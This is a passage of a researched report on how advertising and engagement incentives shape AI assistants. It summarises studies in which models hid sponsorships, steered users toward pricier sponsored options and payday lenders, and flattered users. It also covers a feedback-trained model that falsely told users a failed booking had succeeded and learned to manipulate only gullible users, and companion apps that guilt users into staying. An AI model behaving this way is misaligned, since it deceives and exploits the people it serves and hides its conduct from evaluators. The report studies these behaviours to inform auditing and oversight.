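The researchers used their own ranking systems, so the effect in ChatGPT could be larger or smaller. They also gave hints to only one ad at a time. If every advertiser writes hints, many of the gains will cancel out, because one ad can move up the ranking only if another moves down.

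These hints affect the choice of ad, not the answer. Sponsored text on the open web can affect the answer, because an assistant may use it as a source. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* describes how the magazine TIME creates articles for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for assistants, and lets brands pay to have information included. An assistant may drop the "sponsored" label when it combines several sources into a recommendation. Perplexity reportedly blocked the sponsored material, calling the approach potential "cloaking". A provider could keep its promise to take no money for answers and still repeat claims that somebody else was paid to publish.

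### What models do when told to favor a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The company's standing instructions encouraged the model to favor those airlines but let it decide. When a user asked for a flight, the model had two to choose from, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

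Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and admitted the sponsorship. In a third, someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions promoted payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans. The rates for four of the models were:

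| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

Of the four models, Claude was the best at protecting users' money but the worst at telling them about the sponsorship. A model can therefore serve users' interests in one respect but not in another, which a single "trustworthiness" score would not show. A provider could improve disclosure by telling the model to mention sponsorship or by adding a label itself.

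Except for some weaker models, the models rarely hid prices, and the researchers found no false statements about the flights. The researchers also gave every model a math problem it could solve, along with instructions that promoted paid study services. All the models tried to solve the problem, though some also recommended a service. The bias was mostly in what the models emphasized or left out, which a fact-checker would miss.

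Across all the models, assistants also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49%). That may be partly reasonable. The researchers define a flight's cost to the user as its price divided by her wealth, so an extra $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. But the same inference about wealth can also be used against users, and a few models favored the sponsor more with poorer people. When users could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

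Most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when told to act only for the customer, but GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini often recommended more, choosing the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A company has to test whether a one-sentence instruction to put customers first works.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, but only 1% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the OpenAI models, the same request reduced the rate from 53% to zero. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the cheaper flight hard to ignore.

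Asking for a table is useful, but people are most likely to do it when they already want to compare. In the test where a person in financial trouble asked for help rather than a comparison of lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of certain lenders or loan types as promotion, even a warning, but they checked a sample of replies and estimated that this inflated the figure by less than 2%.

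These experiments show what models do when a company nudges them toward a sponsor, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave better or worse. Wu and colleagues used only written instructions. A model trained on advertising revenue, as in LLM-Auction, might have no suspicious instruction to find, and asking it for a table might not work as well.

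### Whether people notice and are moved

In a small survey that Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, 31 of 48 people called ads in answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable. More than a third of the comments raised concerns about trust or objectivity, including the fear of being influenced by ads without noticing them.

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, hidden ads or labeled ads. They struggled to detect the ads and didn't clearly prefer the answers without them. Only 4 of the 58 people shown labeled ads clicked the label to learn more, and only 7 people in the whole study clicked any link in an answer.

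A hidden ad can still influence what people buy later even if nobody clicks it, so the low number of clicks doesn't show that the ads failed. The study raises a greater concern about whether users will discipline providers, because people who would leave over hidden ads can do so only if they find out about them.

Language models can be persuasive, at least in open argument. Maier and colleagues cite a large randomized trial by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Shopping conversations differ from debates, though, because someone who asks which mattress to buy may have no opinion to defend and wants help deciding.

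Even a small effect can be worth a lot to an advertiser. Suppose hidden promotion raises the share of users who buy a certain mattress by 1 percentage point. That is ten more sales for every 1,000 people who ask about mattresses. If the mattress company would pay $80 per sale, as the furniture shop did in the earlier example, the promotion is worth $800, while 1,000 ordinary ads cost $60 at OpenAI's launch price.

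### When the advertiser's agent does the talking

OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which it began testing in September 2026, avoid hidden influence because the user chooses to talk to a business and the business's agent answers. OpenAI's promise of independent answers doesn't apply to that conversation, since ChatGPT isn't giving the advice.

In the formula from the mattress example, a moving company's agent would give nearly all the weight to the company's revenue. It would give weight to Ana's benefit mainly because an unhappy customer might cancel or leave a bad review. This is fine if she knows she is dealing with a salesperson. People have long bought from salespeople and know not to tell them how much they are willing to pay.

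But she may have just told ChatGPT exactly that. If the business's agent appears in the same app and writes in the same friendly tone, she may keep talking as she would to an adviser, even though the business sees what she sends. A moving company that learns she has to leave by Friday has less reason to offer a discount. OpenAI could help by making the switch to the agent very visible and by not passing on anything from the earlier chat without her consent.

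Such agents may become common if they sell well. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* describes a similar format that Smartly, an advertising technology firm, offers on Meta's platforms. Clicking an ad opens a separate window with a shopping agent. Smartly says this produces five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads, though it sells the format and has reason to present it favorably. If the figure is even roughly right, advertisers would pay much more for these conversations than for ordinary ads, and a provider would gain by steering users into them.

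Wu and colleagues' experiments may apply more to these agents than to ChatGPT's own answers. Like these agents, their travel assistant worked for a company with something to sell, and its users had no particular reason to expect bias toward certain airlines. The researchers argue that website operators, not only the companies that build the models, should be responsible for what their chatbots do.

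### What outside tests of ChatGPT can show

SE Ranking, which sells software for search marketing, compared the sources cited in ChatGPT's answers with the ads beneath them. The advertiser was among the cited sources in 3.6% of ad placements, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. The share in Google's AI Mode was 11.5%, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

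These figures are evidence against the crudest kind of favoritism, in which buying an ad also buys a place in the answer. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the question, which would be odd if the same system had written the ad and the answer together.

But citation counts don't measure recommendations, since an answer can praise a company while citing a newspaper. The figures also don't show how often the same companies would have been cited without ads. An increase from 2% to 3.6% would be large, while a drop from 5% to 3.6% would suggest that ads hurt them. Google's higher figure doesn't prove favoritism either, because large, well-known companies may both advertise more and get cited more.

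An early study by Friedler, Lurie and their colleagues looked at who sees ChatGPT's ads. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds and recorded 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations. Lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads, whatever their race, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This matters for fairness, but it doesn't show whether the answers above the ads changed.

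An adequate audit would start with matched accounts. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and tools, so auditors could ask the same questions on free accounts with and without ads, at the same time and with the same chat history. Comparing free and paid accounts would work less well, since subscribers may get a different model. The auditors would record how often and how favorably the assistant recommended each company.

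A model's replies vary even when nothing has changed, so detecting a rise in recommendations from 10% to 11% would take roughly 15,000 answers from each group. An effect of that size would be easy to miss when checking answers by hand but could be worth a lot of money.

The next step would be to compare how often assistants recommend companies before and after they begin to advertise. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a moving company in 10% of relevant answers before the company buys ads and in 13% afterwards, while similar companies that don't advertise rise from 10% to 12% over the same period. Buying ads would then account for at most about 1 point of the 3-point increase, and perhaps less, because a company that starts advertising in ChatGPT may also be improving its website.

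The auditors would probably use another language model to grade so many answers, and would have to check the grader carefully. When Maier and colleagues first repeated Wu and colleagues' work, their results showed models hiding sponsorship in 3% of cases instead of about 96%. Their grader had counted the word "sponsoring" in the models' private reasoning as disclosure to the user. A similar mistake in an audit could clear a company that was hiding its sponsors.

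Auditors should also measure what people do with the answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) is a good model. Participants chose an e-book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot, and some of the chatbots had instructions to promote sponsored books. The researchers recorded whether people picked a sponsored book, whether they noticed any persuasion, and whether they kept the book when offered $1 instead. The last measure helps separate a good recommendation from a successful sales pitch, since someone who was talked into a book she doesn't want will probably take the dollar.

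None of these tests would detect a change that affected every user equally. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk more about products in general, accounts with and without ads would get the same altered answers. Auditors could ask each new version a fixed set of questions, such as how to sleep better, and count how often it suggested buying something. But the count might rise for reasons other than advertising, such as users liking product suggestions.

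To find out why it rose, they would need to see how OpenAI trains its models and chooses between versions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly argues that users can't check for subtle favoritism without access to the training data and fine-tuning. An auditor might not need all of that. The most useful records would show what OpenAI measured before releasing each version, and whether advertising revenue was among the measures.

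## Whether engagement and user feedback bend assistants without any advertiser

In April 2025, about nine months before announcing that it would sell ads, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. No advertiser stood to gain from the flattery. Providers choose between versions of a model partly by how users rate the answers, how often they come back and whether they renew. Flattery can improve all three, so a product can become more flattering even if nobody at the company intends it.

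### From a thumbs-up to a changed reply

Suppose Ana tells her assistant that she wants to quit her job and sell candles online when she moves to Denver. Her savings would last two months. A frank reply would point this out and suggest trying the business on weekends first, while a flattering one would praise her courage and offer to design a logo. Users can rate such replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company stores the ratings with the text.

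The company can then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from a reply's text how likely users are to approve of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists user approval as one of several reward signals, along with whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. During training, the assistant writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a rating based on these signals, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

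The weight given to each signal can affect which reply scores higher. Suppose the other signals give the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the reward model predicts approval of 0.4 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. The switch comes at about 29%. Approval plays the same role here as revenue did in the mattress example.

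The company then tests a few trained versions on small groups of users, which is called an A/B test. It releases the version with the best results to everyone, and their clicks become data for the next round. Users' slight preference for flattery can therefore influence the assistant twice, first in training and again when managers choose which version to release.

On average, people seem to prefer agreeable replies only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, the winning reply was more agreeable in 28% of comparisons, less agreeable in 20%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of this agreement was harmless because the user was often right.

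But when users made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of agreement grew to 23 percentage points. The gap was slightly negative in a collection from annotators in five countries, built to study diverse values. The collections differ in other ways too, but ordinary users, whose clicks a provider gets for free, may be less likely than recruited annotators to reward an unwelcome correction.

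A company can end up with a sycophantic model without using click data. Bhattacharjee and her colleagues at Meta had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained some versions of a small model on instructions for 20 such values and others on instructions for the opposite values. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Still, some sycophancy probably comes from careless instructions and has little to do with money.

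### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

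Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and the company had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

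For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the more flattering version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people and keep the conversation going. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't say that return visits influenced the decision. If the employees are right, the company chose this version partly because people came back to it more often.

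In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Ana can rate the reply about her candles within seconds, but she may not find out for months whether it was good advice. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

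The rollback didn't end the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from March, but Sam Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included that version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

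### How a model can learn whom to flatter

Feedback from a few people can change how a model treats them without changing how it treats everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

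In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage harmful behavior.

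The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

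Attempts to fix this were only partly successful. The harmful behavior barely declined even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting the assistant went from lying about bookings to talking people out of making them. For instance, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

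Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, and the models were small by current standards (8 to 27 billion parameters). But the experiment shows that inferred attributes can be useful without an advertising profile. The model learned to use clues about who was easily swayed because doing so raised its score. An assistant with memory would have far more of these clues, and a provider that looked only at average ratings might see only improvement.

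### Replies that delay a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, depend on engagement more openly than general assistants do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked the replies by hand for manipulation.

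| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app, the average was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm.

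To test whether such lines work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After a guilt-inducing line, "I exist solely for you, remember?", they stayed for 42 seconds.

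Curiosity explained the strongest effect, and anger led some people to write back after the pushier lines. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Among a sample of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the curiosity line worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. But each experiment lasted a single session, and a line that holds someone for an extra 82 seconds may not keep them using the app for another month.

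General assistants have improved since then, though unevenly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, the newest from September 2026, on 969 messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten versions. They checked the replies against nine rules, including bans on unsolicited flattery, posing as a substitute for human company, and hooks that extend a conversation beyond what the user wanted.

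The newest Grok model broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, compared with 67.3% for one released 19 months earlier. OpenAI's rate fell from 27.2% for GPT-5.5 to 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% over about seven months. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%. The researchers chose messages that had caused problems for older models, so ordinary conversations would produce much lower rates. The rates also include problems unrelated to engagement, such as not making clear that the user is talking to an AI.

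Models did worse in longer conversations. Grok's newest model broke at least one rule in 39% of them, compared with 32% of single messages, partly because longer conversations contain more replies to check.

### Drawing out and remembering personal details

A company that wants people to reveal more about themselves can instruct a chatbot to ask. In 2025 Xiao Zhan and colleagues at King's College London published a randomized trial with 502 people, in which chatbots with hidden instructions to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective approach was social. The chatbot responded warmly and built up a friendly give-and-take, which raised relatively few concerns among participants. In the earlier experiment on personality, a chatbot that drew people out also made better guesses about them.

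There is no public evidence that a major provider gives its general assistant such instructions, but user feedback could produce a milder version of the same behavior without them. If warm personal questions make people rate a chat more highly or return the next day, a company that selects for those results will tend to get an assistant that asks more such questions. The questions may well lead to better advice, but they also give the provider more to store. Since people already share more with an assistant that has memory, each disclosure could make the next one more likely.

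What the assistant remembers about a user can then make it more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with an invented person when it shouldn't. They gave the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

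Adding someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about math and science slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone can't explain the result. The right profile added less when a long conversation separated it from the question. It added 3.9 points after a conversation about math and science, but 1.8 after one of the invented person's own conversations, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information. The people were invented and the messages were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't measure how often memory misleads a real assistant.

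*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar link between memory profiles and agreement, with exceptions. Profiles didn't increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building them, and context about the user didn't increase it in GPT-5.1. After the April episode, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments suggest a broader effect, at least when a profile appears right next to the question.

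An assistant's memory can bias its answers even when the user expresses no opinion in the current chat. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways this happens: the assistant repeats a stored belief, flatters the user's self-image, or defers to expertise the user once claimed. Suppose ChatGPT has saved that Ana distrusts steroid creams. In a later chat, she asks an open question about treating her eczema, and the assistant leaves out steroid creams, a standard treatment. She might give the answer a thumbs-up because it fits her views.

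### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI states in its advertising principles, "We don't optimize for time spent." Most of the public evidence about what the company does optimize concerns how often people come back.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

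According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian*, The Information reported signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence when OpenAI fine-tuned its models. ChatGPT had begun ending many answers with several suggestions for what to ask next.

*Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the users' choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did well with users but improved little in science or reasoning. Staff had warned against overusing the method. In December 2025, eight months after the sycophantic update, Altman was still calling for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's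 *Sweating AI Bullets*.

All of this could be true without contradicting OpenAI's statement. Suppose people use one version of ChatGPT three days a week for 20 minutes a day, and another six days a week for 9 minutes a day. Choosing the second version would double the number of days people use it but reduce their total time from 60 minutes a week to 54. The company would have chosen the more habit-forming version without optimizing for time spent. On a free plan, more frequent visits also create more opportunities to show ads.

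The reports describe 2025. OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026 and may have changed its methods since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) confirms that the company still tracks how often people use ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task, but a company can track these measures without training its models to raise them. People may also return because the answers are good. It would be more useful to know how OpenAI decides what to do when a version brings people back more often but its own testers think it flatters them.

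After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### What pushes the other way

When users mocked the new version in April 2025, OpenAI began to undo it within three days. But people can punish only the manipulation they notice. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people how likely they would be to stop using an app after different replies to a goodbye. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the curiosity line, which had kept people longest in the earlier experiment. A company worried about its reputation would therefore drop the clumsy tactics but might keep the most effective one.

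Competition can reward assistants for validating users or for challenging them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. When Turley declared the Code Orange that October, he told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI now lets people choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". This respects their wishes, but someone who chooses a friendly assistant may not want it to agree with their mistakes.

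Business customers give AI providers a more reliable incentive to make assistants accurate. A software company gains nothing from a coding assistant that praises broken code, and it can measure the damage. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and with businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Losses like these give OpenAI a reason to make its models more accurate for everyone. But it could also keep a warmer version for consumers, who can't test advice about quitting a job the way a company tests code.

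Training against sycophancy works when a company makes the effort. Grok's improvement took 19 months. Huang and colleagues found the newest models' gains on unpublished conversations, so the developers can't simply have trained on the test. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to be enough. A Grok model beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are more capable, and giving a model more time to reason didn't help.

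### Whether subscription firms differ

A provider that sells ads can earn money from every extra conversation. At OpenAI's launch price, one ad brings in 6 cents, so a provider would make 4 cents on a chat that shows one ad and costs 2 cents to run. An extra chat with a subscriber would also cost 2 cents but bring in nothing, unless it made the subscriber more likely to renew.

Renewals can be worth a lot, though. In the earlier example, cutting monthly cancellations from 5% to 4.5% was worth about $22 per subscriber. If flattery achieved that, the provider would make more money unless the flattery also led the subscriber to start more than about 50 extra chats a month. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to keep people talking but leave most of the incentive to please them. OpenAI has faced this pressure. Bloomberg reported that subscriber losses remained a challenge for the company.

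The GPT-4o episode fits this reasoning, because ChatGPT had subscribers and no ads when it happened. The rankings of newer models fit it too, since Claude, whose maker refuses ads, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on Huang and colleagues' rules. In the profile experiment, however, a Claude model was the least affected of the 14. Neither result closely matches how the companies earn their money.

Among the companion apps, the three with ads manipulated users in 43% of goodbyes on average, and the two that sold paid extras without ads did so in 29%. The gap suggests that advertising contributes to manipulation, but five apps are too few to establish this, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it had ads. Flourish, which had neither ads nor paid extras, produced no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes. Its makers designed it for mental wellness and run it as a public benefit corporation,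 so its purpose may explain the result just as well as its lack of ads does.
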